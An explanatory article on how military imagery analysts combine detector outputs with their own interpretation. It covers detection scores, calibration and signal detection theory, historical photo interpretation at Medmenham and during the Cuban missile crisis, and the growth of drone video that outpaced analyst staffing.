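# How imagery analysts combine machine detections with their own interpretation

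## What does an imagery analyst do, and what does a detector add?

Imagery analysts examine satellite and aerial pictures of the ground and report the activity they show, which is usually military. Armed forces call this examination exploitation, and they use the abbreviation PED (processing, exploitation and dissemination) for the whole process of turning raw collection into reports for commanders and governments. In the United States, the work is done by the armed services and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies imagery intelligence to the military and policymakers. Analysts increasingly work with detectors, which are programs that mark places in an image where an aircraft, a vehicle or a missile launcher may be. Detectors are usually neural networks trained on many labelled examples. An analyst who once searched a whole scene by eye may now spend much of a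 shift judging the detector's marks.

Governments keep most operational results secret, so outsiders know little about how well analysts and detectors work together. Some evidence comes from published experiments on satellite images. More comes from breast-cancer screening, because radiologists also search many images for something rare and their results are published.

### Still images and live video

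Analysts need much the same basic skill for still pictures and for video, according to *Flexibility Versus Expertise* (Hollock, 2017), a US Air Force staff college paper. They have to recognise forces and equipment, and know a target area well enough to notice what has changed since the day before. The working day differs a good deal between still pictures and video, however.

At the Air Force ground stations that Hollock describes, a more experienced colleague gives the still-imagery analyst one image at a time, taken by a high-flying aircraft such as the U-2 or the Global Hawk drone. The analyst researches the place, reviews earlier intelligence on it, consults colleagues and builds a product for whoever requested the image. Most requests are meant to update the order of battle, the running account of which units and equipment a force has and where they are, so the deadline is usually looser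 than in video work. Earlier coverage matters as much as the new image, because six launchers at a base may be routine or may mean that two have left since last week. NGA's *Imagery Analyst* (2026), a vacancy notice posted in March, lists research across several kinds of intelligence and maintaining databases among the duties. It also requires depth perception and a steady hand, and lists experience with computer vision as desirable.

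Some of the stills come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends out microwave pulses and records their echoes as the aircraft or satellite moves. A computer then combines the echoes as though one very long antenna had received them, which sharpens the picture. SAR works at night and through cloud, but brightness in the image shows how strongly a surface reflected the pulse back, rather than how it would look to the eye. A metal vehicle can appear as a cluster of bright points and calm water as black, while a tall mast seems to lean towards the sensor. Hollock treats reading SAR images as a separate skill and notes that proficient analysts can point out features and changes that others cannot.

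Analyzing full-motion video (FMV), which runs at television-like frame rates and usually comes from a drone, is a different kind of job. RAND's *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012) describes the small team, or exploitation cell, that handles one feed. One analyst watches the screen without a break. Another communicates with the pilot, the sensor operator and the unit on the ground, mostly by typing in several chat rooms at once, and a supervisor oversees both. The camera's view is narrow, and people in the trade compare it to looking through a soda straw. Hollock writes that a drone may circle one place for an entire shift without anything significant happening, or it may follow a fleeing vehicle or watch over troops under fire. If the aircraft is armed, the analysts must also warn the pilot of civilians at risk, or of a possible breach of the law of armed conflict,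 before any weapon is released.

Still-imagery and video analysts differ most in how much time they have. In a briefing on its Pathfinder programme, NIMA, the NGA's predecessor, distinguished real-time video work, where the analyst extracts information "instantaneously or within seconds", from follow-on exploitation. *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* describes the live crews' exchange with the supported unit as their main product, and the written report as largely a record of that exchange. The RAND team watched one analyst, an hour after an incident, hand the report editor a sketch on a sticky note to show which screenshots to use. An NGA notice for video analysts asks for typing, multitasking and critical thinking, on shifts that run day and night, seven days a week. A still-imagery analyst has time to check a detector's mark against last month's picture, while a video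 analyst may have to accept or dismiss it before the vehicle drives out of view.

### What a detector puts on the screen

A detection normally consists of a box drawn around part of the image, a class label such as "launcher" or "truck", and a confidence score. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes how one common family of detectors calculates the score. For each candidate box, the network produces an "objectness" value between 0 and 1 for whether the box contains any object, and a probability for each possible class. The confidence score is the objectness multiplied by the class probability, so a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a launcher probability of 0.8 gets 0.72.

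The network can produce thousands of boxes for a single image, many of them overlapping. A clean-up step keeps the best-scoring box in each overlapping group. Software then discards every box that scores below a chosen alert threshold, and the analyst sees the rest.

In overhead imagery, ships and aircraft lie at any angle and often close together, so many detectors built for it draw rotated boxes. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026), a design for running detection on board a satellite, puts the class, confidence, rotated outline and geographic position into one structured record. Military video has a metadata standard for recording detections. According to ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, a software vendor's documentation, the standard has fields for the corners of each target's box and for a confidence level. It also has separate fields for the number of targets detected in a frame and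 the number reported, so software can report fewer targets than it detects.

A score of 0.72 means a 72 percent chance that the launcher is real only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example that detections scored 0.8 by a calibrated detector are right about 80 percent of the time. Calibration often fails when the imagery differs from the detector's training data. The scores may then be too high or too low, by amounts that vary with class, object size or region. So a score of 0.72 can deserve more trust on an airfield in one country than on a truck park in another.

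The parts of the image without boxes are even harder to interpret. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger and Maag, 2025) points out that an ordinary detector doesn't estimate the chance that an unmarked area is truly empty. A missed object also has no score, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes as a difficulty in measuring calibration. An analyst looking at an unmarked area cannot tell whether the detector produced no box there or one that scored just below the threshold. How far the analyst can trust that the area is empty depends on how often the detector misses such objects in such terrain, which someone has to measure separately.

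A detector's box marks where a launcher is, but the analyst still has to work out whether the launcher is a decoy, how long it has been there and what its arrival means. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a public page on the agency's programmes, describes roughly this division of labour: software sifts the data, sends alerts and directs analysts to unusual activity, and the analysts supply context. The page also credits the software with greater speed and scale but gives no figures.

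### Counting hits and errors

Suppose an analyst looks at 100 scenes, 10 of which contain a launcher. Prevalence, the share of scenes with a target, is 10 percent. A hit is a report of a launcher that is there, a miss is a launcher the analyst fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of a launcher in an empty scene. Recall is the share of real launchers that the analyst reports. Precision is the share of reports that are right. The table gives made-up results for three analysts who look at the same 100 scenes.

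| Analyst | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Empty scenes correctly passed | Recall | Precision | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 4 | 5 | 85 | 60% | 55% | 1.85 | 0.67 |
| Liberal | 8 | 2 | 14 | 76 | 80% | 36% | 1.85 | 0.09 |
| Sharper | 8 | 2 | 5 | 85 | 80% | 62% | 2.43 | 0.38 |

The liberal analyst has higher recall than the cautious one and the same recall as the sharper one. The liberal analyst found two more launchers than the cautious one but also raised nine more false alarms. The liberal analyst is no better than the cautious one at telling launchers from other objects, but reports a launcher on weaker evidence.

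Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such counts, puts numbers on the difference. It assumes that every scene gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. Across empty scenes that amount varies around one average, and across scenes with a launcher it varies around a higher one, in two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence at which the observer starts to say "target", measured from the midpoint between the averages. A high criterion means a demanding observer. With H for the hit rate, which is the same as recall, and F for the share of empty scenes that draw a false alarm,

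d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. For the cautious analyst H is 6/10 and F is 5/90, so d' is 0.25 + 1.59, or about 1.85. For the liberal analyst H is 8/10 and F is 14/90, and 0.84 + 1.01 again comes to about 1.85. Only the criterion has moved. Lowering a detector's alert threshold has the same effect: more hits and more false alarms from an unchanged ability to tell them apart.

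Precision also depends on prevalence, so a figure measured in a test may not hold in the field. If the cautious analyst keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates but the 10 launchers are spread over 1,000 scenes, the 6 hits come with 55 false alarms, and precision drops from 55 percent to about 10 percent. All of these figures are also uncertain because there are only 10 targets. One more hit would raise the cautious analyst's d' from 1.85 to 2.12.

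Because a predicted box can be partly right, testers also need a rule for what counts as a hit. They usually divide the area the predicted box shares with the true one by the total area the two cover, and count a hit when the result exceeds a set value, often 0.5, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* explains. An analyst who only needs to know where to look might accept a much looser fit.

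### Four ways to join person and machine

The filter, or machine-first workflow, takes the least human time. Software screens all the imagery, and the analyst examines only what it flags. The analyst can reject the detector's false alarms but cannot recover its misses, because those places never come up for review. Any real targets the analyst wrongly rejects are lost too. If the detector flags 9 launchers in 10 and the analyst accepts 8 of those 9, the pair has a recall of 80 percent, and even a perfect analyst could not raise it above 90 percent.

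Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) show the trade-off between false alarms and missed sites in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*. They ran a detector over some 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China that held 16 known missile sites. It flagged all 16, along with 338 false alarms. They then searched each flagged place for smaller features of a missile site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and used the results to prune the list. One version kept all 16 sites and cut the false alarms to 39. Another, which struck the best balance of precision and recall, left only 11 false alarms but dropped a site. An analyst given that shorter list would have 26 places to check and no indication that a site was missing.

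The detector still saves a lot of time. Cannaday and colleagues report that in an earlier study of the same area, reviewing about 2,100 flagged places took 42 minutes on average, 81 times faster than a traditional visual search. Two of the 16 sites, both newer, came to light in that study, so a recall of 100 percent here covers only the known sites. Breast screening has filters as well. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies, some of which simulated using software to clear the lowest-risk examinations with no human reader. In those simulations, the software cleared between 20 and 70 percent of examinations.

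With cueing, the detector marks places and the person still searches the whole scene. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) studied this kind of highlighting with a civilian version of the task, in which people look for one fast-food chain's restaurants in grey satellite images. Cueing lets the analyst correct both kinds of machine error, by rejecting a bad mark or by finding a launcher the detector missed. But finding missed launchers depends on the analyst searching unmarked ground as carefully as before, and there is reason to worry that this won't happen. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, concludes that assistance can raise accuracy, but that suggestions which appear too early or look too certain can cause automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence.

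One remedy in that review is to have the analyst read the image first and see the detector's marks afterwards. The detector then serves as a check and can catch a launcher the analyst missed. Because the analyst's first answer is already recorded, any later change is visible. This method can't catch a launcher that both miss, and it doesn't correct the analyst's false alarms unless the software is set to query any reported target that lacks a matching detection. The analyst must do a full search and then review the marks, so the method suits a few important scenes or the later study of recorded video much better than a live feed.

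In the last arrangement, the person and the detector reach separate verdicts, and a rule combines them. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every examination, so researchers have tried replacing one of them with software. Sossavi and colleagues found two main rules. Under an "either-positive" rule, the woman returns for more tests if either the radiologist or the software calls the images abnormal. This catches abnormalities that only one of them detects, but it also keeps the false alarms of both. Under arbitration, another human reader settles disagreements. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) tested two variants of arbitration. In one, the software's verdict replaces the second reader's whenever it matches the first reader's, and in the other, only when both would clear the case.

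No rule for combining the two verdicts can help when both are wrong in the same direction, so the value of a second opinion depends heavily on whether the person and the machine fail on the same cases. Suppose a person and a detector each find 80 launchers in 100. If their misses are unrelated, a rule that accepts a detection from either one finds 96, and a rule that requires both to agree finds 64. If they miss the same 20, both rules find 80, the same number that either would find alone. Good camouflage may well hide a launcher from both. Data from breast cancer screening fall between these extremes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared two human readers with one human reader plus software, and found that the two approaches caught many, but not all, of the same cancers. The reader with software found more cancers in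 total but missed 40 that the two human readers had caught.

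## How did photo interpreters work before automated detection?

Photo interpreters, the forerunners of today's imagery analysts, searched every photograph by eye. Participants' accounts and archival records fully document two searches, the British hunt for German secret weapons in 1943 and the American discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. In both cases, interpreters had important objects on film for some time before anyone recognised them.

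### Three phases at Medmenham

Britain concentrated the work at RAF Medmenham, a country house in Buckinghamshire. Veterans described it at a seminar, printed as the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Photographic Reconnaissance in World War II* (1991). Douglas Kendall, a senior interpreter, remembered about 3,000 staff, just over 500 of them interpreters. He described three phases of work that differed in urgency. In the first, interpreters at the airfield reported enemy movements within an hour of the aircraft's landing, often straight from the negatives. In the second, staff at Medmenham gathered the past 24 hours' photographs from all over enemy-held territory and compared them with earlier sorties. In the third, more than twenty specialist sections each followed a single subject. For instance, interpreters reported every six months how many U-boats were under construction and when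 they would probably enter service.

The photographs had to be at a large enough scale to be useful. Scale is the focal length of the lens divided by the aircraft's height, so a 36-inch lens at 30,000 feet (360,000 inches) gives 1:10,000. The first high-altitude pictures were at 1:60,000, so a 20-foot lorry was a tenth of a millimetre long in the photograph. Kendall recalled that interpreters could make out roads and railways at this scale but could not identify the traffic on them. Longer lenses increased the scale to 1:10,000, which made the same lorry six-tenths of a millimetre long.

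Interpreters used a stereoscope to see relief. The camera took pictures that overlapped by 50 or 60 percent, as Caird Publications' *RAF Reconnaissance Bits* explains, so every place appeared in two prints taken from slightly different positions. With one print in front of each eye, the interpreter saw buildings and embankments stand up from the ground. Interpreters could also calculate an object's height from its shadow. On level ground, the height is the shadow's length multiplied by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, which can be calculated from the date, time and latitude. With the sun at 30 degrees, an object with a 69-foot shadow is about 40 feet tall. Alfred Stephenson, who ran the training courses, said that some recruits had not done arithmetic for years. They left shadow heights to a specialist with an instrument called the altazimeter.

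Second-phase interpreters spent much of each shift comparing photographs. Diana Cussons, who worked twelve hours at a stretch with at most six others, said they identified the place in a photograph, found earlier coverage of it, and looked for what had appeared or disappeared. They followed ports and airfields from northern Norway to Genoa and came to know them intimately.

Repeated coverage could also reveal objects too faint to recognise in a single photograph. R. V. Jones, a scientific intelligence officer, spent months looking for the German radio-beam stations that guided bombers to Britain. A typical station had a turntable 100 feet across, but the photographs were hardly good enough to show it. In September 1940 Jones found one near Cap de la Hague because its cross-beam had changed position between two successive photographs.

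### The search at Peenemünde

In April 1943 the Air Ministry ordered a search for secret weapons at Peenemünde, a German test centre on the Baltic coast. Nobody was sure what kind of weapon to expect. By the end of May Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of the official inquiry, was ready to recommend an early attack, although according to the Military Intelligence Museum's *1943 Operation Hydra*, he still thought the site might be developing jet aircraft, rocket torpedoes, long-range rockets or all of them. In June, construction workers from Luxembourg smuggled out a report and a rough sketch map. Using their information, Jones studied the photographs closely and identified objects in them as large rockets.

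Constance Babington Smith, who headed Medmenham's aircraft section, told more of the interpreters' side in her 1957 memoir. The history site Weapons and Warfare quotes her as saying that the June photographs first showed a thick vertical column about 40 feet high. A few days later they showed objects lying on road vehicles, which the interpreters described in their report as "torpedo like objects thirty-eight feet long". The museum credits Jones with the discovery, but in the memoir interpreters measured what were probably the same objects without identifying them. Officials agreed on the objects' size but argued about what they were. Interpreters could measure length on the print, but weight estimates depended on guesses about what was inside. According to Weapons and Warfare, British estimates put the rocket's weight at 40 tons or more, when it weighed just under 13.

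The V-1 flying bomb was much smaller and took longer to find. The RAF Museum's *Constance Babington Smith* (Hendrix, 2019) reports that Babington Smith was ordered to watch Peenemünde for "anything queer", and was later asked to search the photographs again for something smaller than an aircraft already found there. After days with a stereo viewer and a magnifying glass, she spotted a cross-shaped object less than a millimetre long and calculated its wingspan at about 20 feet. At a scale of 1:10,000, that wingspan would measure six-tenths of a millimetre on a print, the same as the lorry.

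*Searching for German Secret Weapons (19 APR 1943)*, from the US military's media service, DVIDS, quotes her own account of finding the ramp. In late November she noticed an earth bank at the edge of a road, supporting a rail that sloped upwards. She could tell the ramp's shape from its shadow. Colleagues had seen similar features and attributed them to nearby dredging works. She asked for newer photographs, and although the prints were poor, they showed that a tiny cross now stood on the ramp. Squadron Leader John Merifield had taken the picture on 28 November after cloud hid Berlin, his main target, according to *Operation CROSSBOW*, from Britain's National Collection of Aerial Photography (NCAP).

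Hendrix says the discovery came from a second look at the photographs, while Babington Smith says it came from new ones. She also remembered requesting pictures that, according to NCAP, were taken because of the weather over Berlin. There were probably two sightings, first of an unexplained small aircraft and then of one on a ramp. The National Archives' *Peenemunde* folder, dated 28 November 1943, contains a page of handwritten interpretation comments that may settle what happened. The ramp alone could have belonged to the dredgers, and the cross alone could have been a small aeroplane, but together they were good evidence of a flying bomb.

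### Why the missiles in Cuba were hard to find

By 1962 the United States had a central unit, the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) in Washington, a predecessor of the NGA. Its interpreters had spent months disproving reports of missiles in Cuba. In an internal CIA review, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, Lehman (1962) counted 211 reports of missile activity from before 1962 and judged them all false or mistaken. Between the end of May and early October, NPIC checked another 138 reports. Only three described missile activity that analysts could not link to the anti-aircraft and coastal missiles then arriving, and the photographs contradicted all three.

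The agencies did not expect bigger missiles either. On 19 September they jointly judged that a Soviet nuclear force in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet policy as they understood it. John McCone, the CIA's director, disagreed by cable. He thought the Soviet Union would build such costly air defences only if it had something to hide, such as medium-range missiles.

The photographs that might have settled the matter had not been taken. Flights on 29 August and 5 September had revealed anti-aircraft missile sites, and officials who feared losing a U-2 spy plane routed the next flights away from them. Bad weather then stretched the four-flight programme over 26 days. Lehman estimated that a U-2 could have photographed the first missile equipment at San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, as early as 17 September, but none did until 14 October.

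Two people on the ground had told the CIA where to look. One saw a convoy in Havana on 12 September carrying long objects under canvas, and the other saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on the 17th. The second report arrived on 27 September, and analysts tentatively concluded that both had seen the same convoy. In the first days of October they wrote a target card requesting a search for the SS-4, a Soviet medium-range missile, in an area between four towns. NGA's *13 Days Over Cuba*, an official history, also credits intercepted signals, but the released text of Lehman's account of the card doesn't.

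### From film to identification

Eight cans of film reached NPIC just before 10 a.m. on 15 October. Vincent DiRenzo, who led the team, recalled 50 years later that the film showed only long, canvas-covered objects, which a layman could have taken for almost anything. *Photo Interpreters Recall Cuban Missile Crisis* (White, 2012) reports that DiRenzo was sure they were missiles but had difficulty convincing others.

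Arthur Lundahl, NPIC's director, listed the evidence in a memorandum reprinted in *Crisis*, a CIA document collection. The interpreters had counted at least 14 canvas-covered trailers, each about 67 feet long and 9 feet wide. At one site, four probable erectors, machines that raise a missile upright, stood roughly in line, with gaps of 850, 700 and 450 feet between them. A missile trailer was lined up with the westernmost erector. About 60 other vehicles and 40 tents were around them.

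Interpreters narrowed down the missile type mainly by length. The trailers looked too big for the SS-2, which could fly 350 nautical miles. That left the SS-3, with a range of about 700, and the SS-4, with about 1,100. In the transcript in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962), Sidney Graybeal, a CIA missile specialist, explains the choice to President Kennedy on 16 October, using pictures of missiles from parades in Moscow. The SS-3 was 68 feet long, and the SS-4 was 73 feet long, including four or five feet of nose cone. If the crews had left the nose cones off, an object that measured 67 feet could be either.

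The missiles' estimated range rose over the evening of the 15th. At 5:30 p.m. interpreters and military analysts told Ray Cline, the CIA's head of analysis, that they had found a base for missiles with a range "upwards of 350 miles". By about 9:30 they had agreed that the range was probably 700 miles and possibly 1,000. Two days after the White House briefing, the CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) identified the missiles as SS-4s, with a range of 1,020 nautical miles.

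It is less clear how much this identification owed to a spy. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer, had passed missile manuals to Western intelligence, and the CIA code-named that material IRONBARK. NGA credits the identification both to the manuals and to the "black books" of parade photographs compiled by NPIC's missile specialist, Jay Quantrill. Joe Bulik, a CIA officer, agreed in an interview for the National Security Archive that analysts could not have made full sense of the photographs without Penkovsky. On 16 October, however, Graybeal based his argument on lengths and parade pictures and left the type open. In another interview for the archive, he said that test ranges and telemetry had already revealed the missiles' range and payload, and that the manuals added the time a crew needed to set one up, fuel it and fire it. The manuals probably mattered more for judging readiness than for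 identifying the missile. But the evaluation of 18 October carried the IRONBARK marking, and a briefer might well have avoided mentioning a secret source two days earlier.

Dino Brugioni, who prepared Lundahl's briefing materials and later wrote the memoir *Eyeball to Eyeball*, also remembered events slightly differently from the documents. At the 2012 reunion, he recalled telling Lundahl on the morning of Saturday 27 October that all 24 launch pads were operational. According to NGA, only five of the six missile sites were operational that morning. The State Department has published an evaluation that all 24 launchers were operational, but it is based mainly on photographs taken that same day.

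### What a labelled box can convey

In Smithsonian magazine's *Analyst from Cuban Missile Crisis to Discuss Role of Aerial Photography*, Brugioni explained that interpreters learned to look for signatures. A signature is a man-made pattern typical of one kind of installation, such as a row of erectors with long trailers and tents behind them. Signatures are reliable when armies follow standard practice at every site. Heitchue (2022) attributes the Soviet failure to hide the Cuban sites to units doing so. A detector's labelled box can convey a signature well if the detector has learned from whole sites and draws the box around the whole site, but not if the box contains only one canvas-covered trailer.

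Association means identifying an object from what is near it. In late October interpreters had still not seen any of the longer-range missiles they expected at Guanajay, but they had found trailers for oxidizer, which rocket fuel needs to burn. The clue can also be the geology of a site. In March 1945 Jones saw sudden activity on several hillsides near the village where Germany's nuclear physicists had gathered, and was about to alert the government. Kendall noticed that every site lay on the same seam of shale, and that the Germans were trying to extract oil. When a detector marks objects in separate boxes, the analyst has to make such connections. The missile-site software that Cannaday and colleagues tested makes some of them, but only in combinations that someone has chosen beforehand, and nobody would have thought to include geology.

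A box also describes a single moment. To tell whether a trailer is new, the analyst or the software has to compare it with earlier images of the same spot, as Cussons did by hand. Earlier images can also rule out a suspicion. At one Cuban port, interpreters wondered whether some tank trailers behind a security fence were connected to nuclear weapons. They found similar trailers in photographs from May 1962, before the fence went up, and concluded that there was no connection, according to an evaluation published by the State Department. By contrast, they concluded from fresh tracks leading to a tent at a missile site that a weapon was close to ready.

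Missing objects can also be evidence. On 16 October Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued that nuclear warheads were probably not at San Cristóbal, because the site did not even have a fence. Graybeal said that interpreters had looked hard for an isolated or specially guarded area and found none. McNamara may have been right about that day, but NPIC later worked out that warhead vans had been at San Cristóbal as early as 23 October. Its review after the crisis also found a warhead-processing base at the port of Mariel in a photograph of patrol boats, according to captions from the National Security Archive. Interpreters who expected fences and guards seem to have passed over both. An absence is strong evidence only if the interpreter knows what the missing object looks like and would have seen it if it were there. The lack of a detection box is weaker evidence still, because the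 detector may have missed the object.

To name an object, interpreters compared it with an interpretation key, a reference collection of pictures, measurements and descriptions, such as Quantrill's black books. The glossary in CIA's *San Cristobal MRBM Launch Site 3 Cuba* is a written example that describes a missile transporter as a six-wheeled trailer covered in canvas. A detector's class label comes from a similar comparison with its training examples, but the analyst cannot tell from the box whether the wheels, the length or the canvas decided it. An interpreter can also report that nothing in the key fits. In early September, analysts found a suspected missile site at Banes, in eastern Cuba, that matched nothing they had seen in the Soviet Union. They reported it as unidentified and took until the 14th to establish that it was for short-range coastal defence. An ordinary detector with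 a fixed list of classes would have given it the nearest label or no box.

A second person also reviewed most identifications. At Medmenham, second-phase interpreters rechecked the first phase's work, and Cline reviewed the evidence before accepting it on 15 October. The reviewer has to look afresh, however, as Babington Smith did at a ramp that colleagues had already explained. A machine detection's box and score don't show whether anyone has checked it or what else the object might be, and a settled label can discourage another look. In late August 1962, refugee reports led the CIA to mark four farms near Sagua la Grande as suspected missile sites. Photographs then showed an anti-aircraft site in the area, and the target card was changed to say so. Lehman warned that this could have led analysts to explain away any later report of larger missiles as part of the air defences. No such report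 came, although Lehman estimated that equipment for medium-range missiles reached Sagua la Grande in the last week of September.

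## Why could analysts no longer keep up with the imagery?

Analysts found the missiles in Cuba on eight cans of film. By 2017, according to Hollock, US Air Force drones were collecting more than 30,000 hours of video a month, about as much as 41 cameras recording nonstop. Other published totals are similar. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015) gives nearly half a million hours a year for drones and other aircraft. Air & Space Magazine's *The Intel Net* puts the archive's yearly growth at about 402,000 hours of video and 2.5 million still images.

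Air Force analysts had to watch all the video that reached their ground stations as it came in, so every extra camera required extra people.

### The staff behind one patrol

The Air Force counts its drones in combat air patrols. One patrol keeps a Predator or Reaper over an area day and night, with several aircraft taking turns. A patrol has a maximum staff of 192, according to RAND's 2012 report, and 84 of them work on processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED). Those 84 are 30 video analysts, 23 analysts of intercepted signals, and 31 maintenance and support staff.

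The 30 video analysts cover all the shifts, including when some of them are on leave or ill. The official standard is a crew of seven on duty at a time. Keeping seven people on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 1,176 hours of work, or about 39 hours for each of the 30 analysts. RAND found that, in practice, the larger ground stations usually ran with three or four people per video feed.

Even the smallest crew must keep one analyst's "eyes on" the screen, so an hour of video takes an hour of one person's full attention, even if nothing happens.

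Security firms save labour by giving each guard several screens, and RAND considered whether the Air Force could do the same. It looked at British experiments from the early 1970s, in which A. H. Tickner and colleagues showed people staged footage of a prison and asked them to press a button when they saw something suspicious. People watching one screen caught every incident. With four or nine screens they caught 83 to 84 percent, and with sixteen they caught at most 64 percent. Footage from fixed prison cameras is much easier to follow than footage from a moving drone, so the results may well overstate how much an analyst with several feeds would catch. RAND advised the Air Force to keep one analyst on each feed that needed live monitoring.

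### Where the 100,000 and the eight million came from

The most alarming forecasts were about a new kind of sensor that films a whole district at once. At a comparable resolution, an ordinary drone camera covers tens or hundreds of square metres. Gorgon Stare, which the Air Force began to deploy on Reapers in 2011, covers several square kilometres at two frames per second. It can transmit ten or more smaller views cut from the full image, each about as wide as an ordinary camera's. Its planned successor, ARGUS, had a 1.8-gigapixel camera that could cover more than 100 square kilometres and supply 65 such views.

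Air Force figures in the RAND report show the number of views rising from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. Sixty patrols with 65 views each would give 3,900. Each patrol's single view already required 30 analysts, so RAND calculated that 3,900 views would require 117,000, about a third of the active-duty Air Force. The table repeats the calculation with smaller crews, assuming that it takes 30/7, or about 4.3, people to fill one seat around the clock.

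| Views watched live | Seats per view | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 1,800 |
| 3,900 | 7 | 117,000 |
| 3,900 | 3.5 | 58,500 |
| 3,900 | 1 | about 16,700 |
| 390 | 1 | about 1,670 |

RAND called 117,000 a fictitious "scare number" and noted that counting the crews actually on duty would halve it. The last two rows are only illustrations and go further than RAND did. They show how much the total depends on assuming that every view needs its own full crew and that someone must watch every view live. Views cut from one image show neighbouring places and may serve the same unit on the ground, so one supervisor and one communicator could cover several. If analysts watched only a tenth of the views live, with one person on each, they would need fewer people than for the original 60.

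The forecast also assumed that the new sensors would arrive on time and in large numbers. Running day and night, 3,900 views would produce about 34 million hours of video a year, nearly seventy times the total the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2015. This comparison is rough because an hour of wide-area footage may count as one hour however many views it contains. But the workforce also grew far more slowly than forecast. RAND cites an estimate of 4,750 PED staff for drones in 2011, and Hollock gives 5,400 people for the whole ground-station network in 2017.

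Officials repeated the number without RAND's warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in March 2012 that Lieutenant General Larry James, the Air Force's intelligence chief, had cited a RAND study which found that the service would need more than 100,000 analysts by 2016. This is almost certainly the same calculation, with the date moved back a year. An earlier version was probably already circulating in the Pentagon. General James Cartwright, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in The Washington Times (2010) that a single Predator with the new sensors would need 2,000 analysts, which is close to the 1,950 needed for 65 views at 30 analysts each.

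In a speech on 5 June 2017, which the agency published as *GEOINT 2017 Symposium* (2017), then NGA director Robert Cardillo said that NGA would need eight million analysts to exploit by hand the commercial satellite imagery it expected over the next 20 years. The figure was not about drones. In another speech, *Small Satellites Big Data*, he left out the word "commercial", so the figure seemed to cover all the imagery NGA would receive. A year later, in *GEOINT 2018 Symposium* (2018), he joked that the agency would be about 7.999 million people short and said the eight million figure was his own projection.

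Cardillo, a former imagery analyst, argued that nobody could keep examining every picture by hand. RAND had made much the same point about video. Neither number is a serious estimate of how many analysts the United States needed, and they can't be compared, since one covers satellite pictures over two decades and the other live video in a single year. In a 2018 article for the trade magazine MS&T, Adams quotes Cardillo as wanting to automate 75 percent of analysts' tasks so that they could concentrate on the hardest problems.

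### Unwatched video, unsearched archives and empty scenes

Officials often described all this as drowning in data, which runs together three problems with different remedies.

Some video went unwatched. In early 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a senior defence intelligence official, told an industry audience about a visit to Baghdad by Frank Kendall, formerly the Pentagon's head of acquisition. Kendall saw video from a small tactical drone and asked who was analysing it. Nobody was, according to Defense News. Five years earlier, RAND had found that the Air Force still had people watching everything that reached its own ground stations. The unwatched imagery probably came mostly from smaller drones and from the parts of wide-area images that stayed in the theatre because sending them took too much bandwidth.

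Analysts' limited capacity also kept some images from being taken, and those images do not appear in any backlog. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, reported for an Air Force advisory panel that commanders were limiting the Global Hawk drone to a small fraction of what its sensors could collect, because analysts could not analyze more than that. Commanders used its radar only for small areas, and only when no other sensor could get the picture.

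Much of the video was watched only once, live. *Motion Imagery Has Significant Post-Real-Time Value*, a slide from NIMA's 1999 briefing on Pathfinder, cites British studies in which live viewing yielded only 30 percent of the available intelligence. The slide doesn't explain how the studies decided what was available, so the percentage is hard to interpret, but a crew following one vehicle plausibly misses other things in the picture. Going back to look for them was difficult. When RAND visited, the ground stations had no common archive that analysts could search, and people exchanged clips by email or file transfer. Other agencies generally received only the written reports, which mostly described events and so were little help to an analyst who wanted to confirm that a road had been quiet for a month.

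More live viewers would not have fixed this. In Adams's article, Cardillo complained that analysts duplicated each other's work on the same video and still missed useful material. RAND recommended a shared database that would link the crew's chat messages to the moments in the video they described. It based the idea on reality television, where producers log what happens as they watch and editors use the notes to find scenes later.

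Analysts also spent hours watching nothing happen. Shanahan described analysts who looked at a compound for 12 hours a day to see whether a white pickup truck came or went. Cartwright called this "Death TV". The analysts needed a reliable alert when the truck moved. Hiring more of them would put someone in front of the unwatched feeds, but most of the recruits would also spend their shifts looking at empty courtyards.

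### Why earlier software did not help

Engineers had worked on such alerts for decades. Target recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s became unreliable when weather, lighting or terrain changed, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026). Most programs for radar images compared each suspicious patch with a library of templates that showed known targets from many angles. An open hatch, an unfamiliar background or some camouflage could spoil the match. Dougherty mentions one programme that spent heavily on its library and then changed the sensor before production, after which the software performed worse. The few successful systems did narrow jobs, such as matching terrain to correct a cruise missile's navigation.

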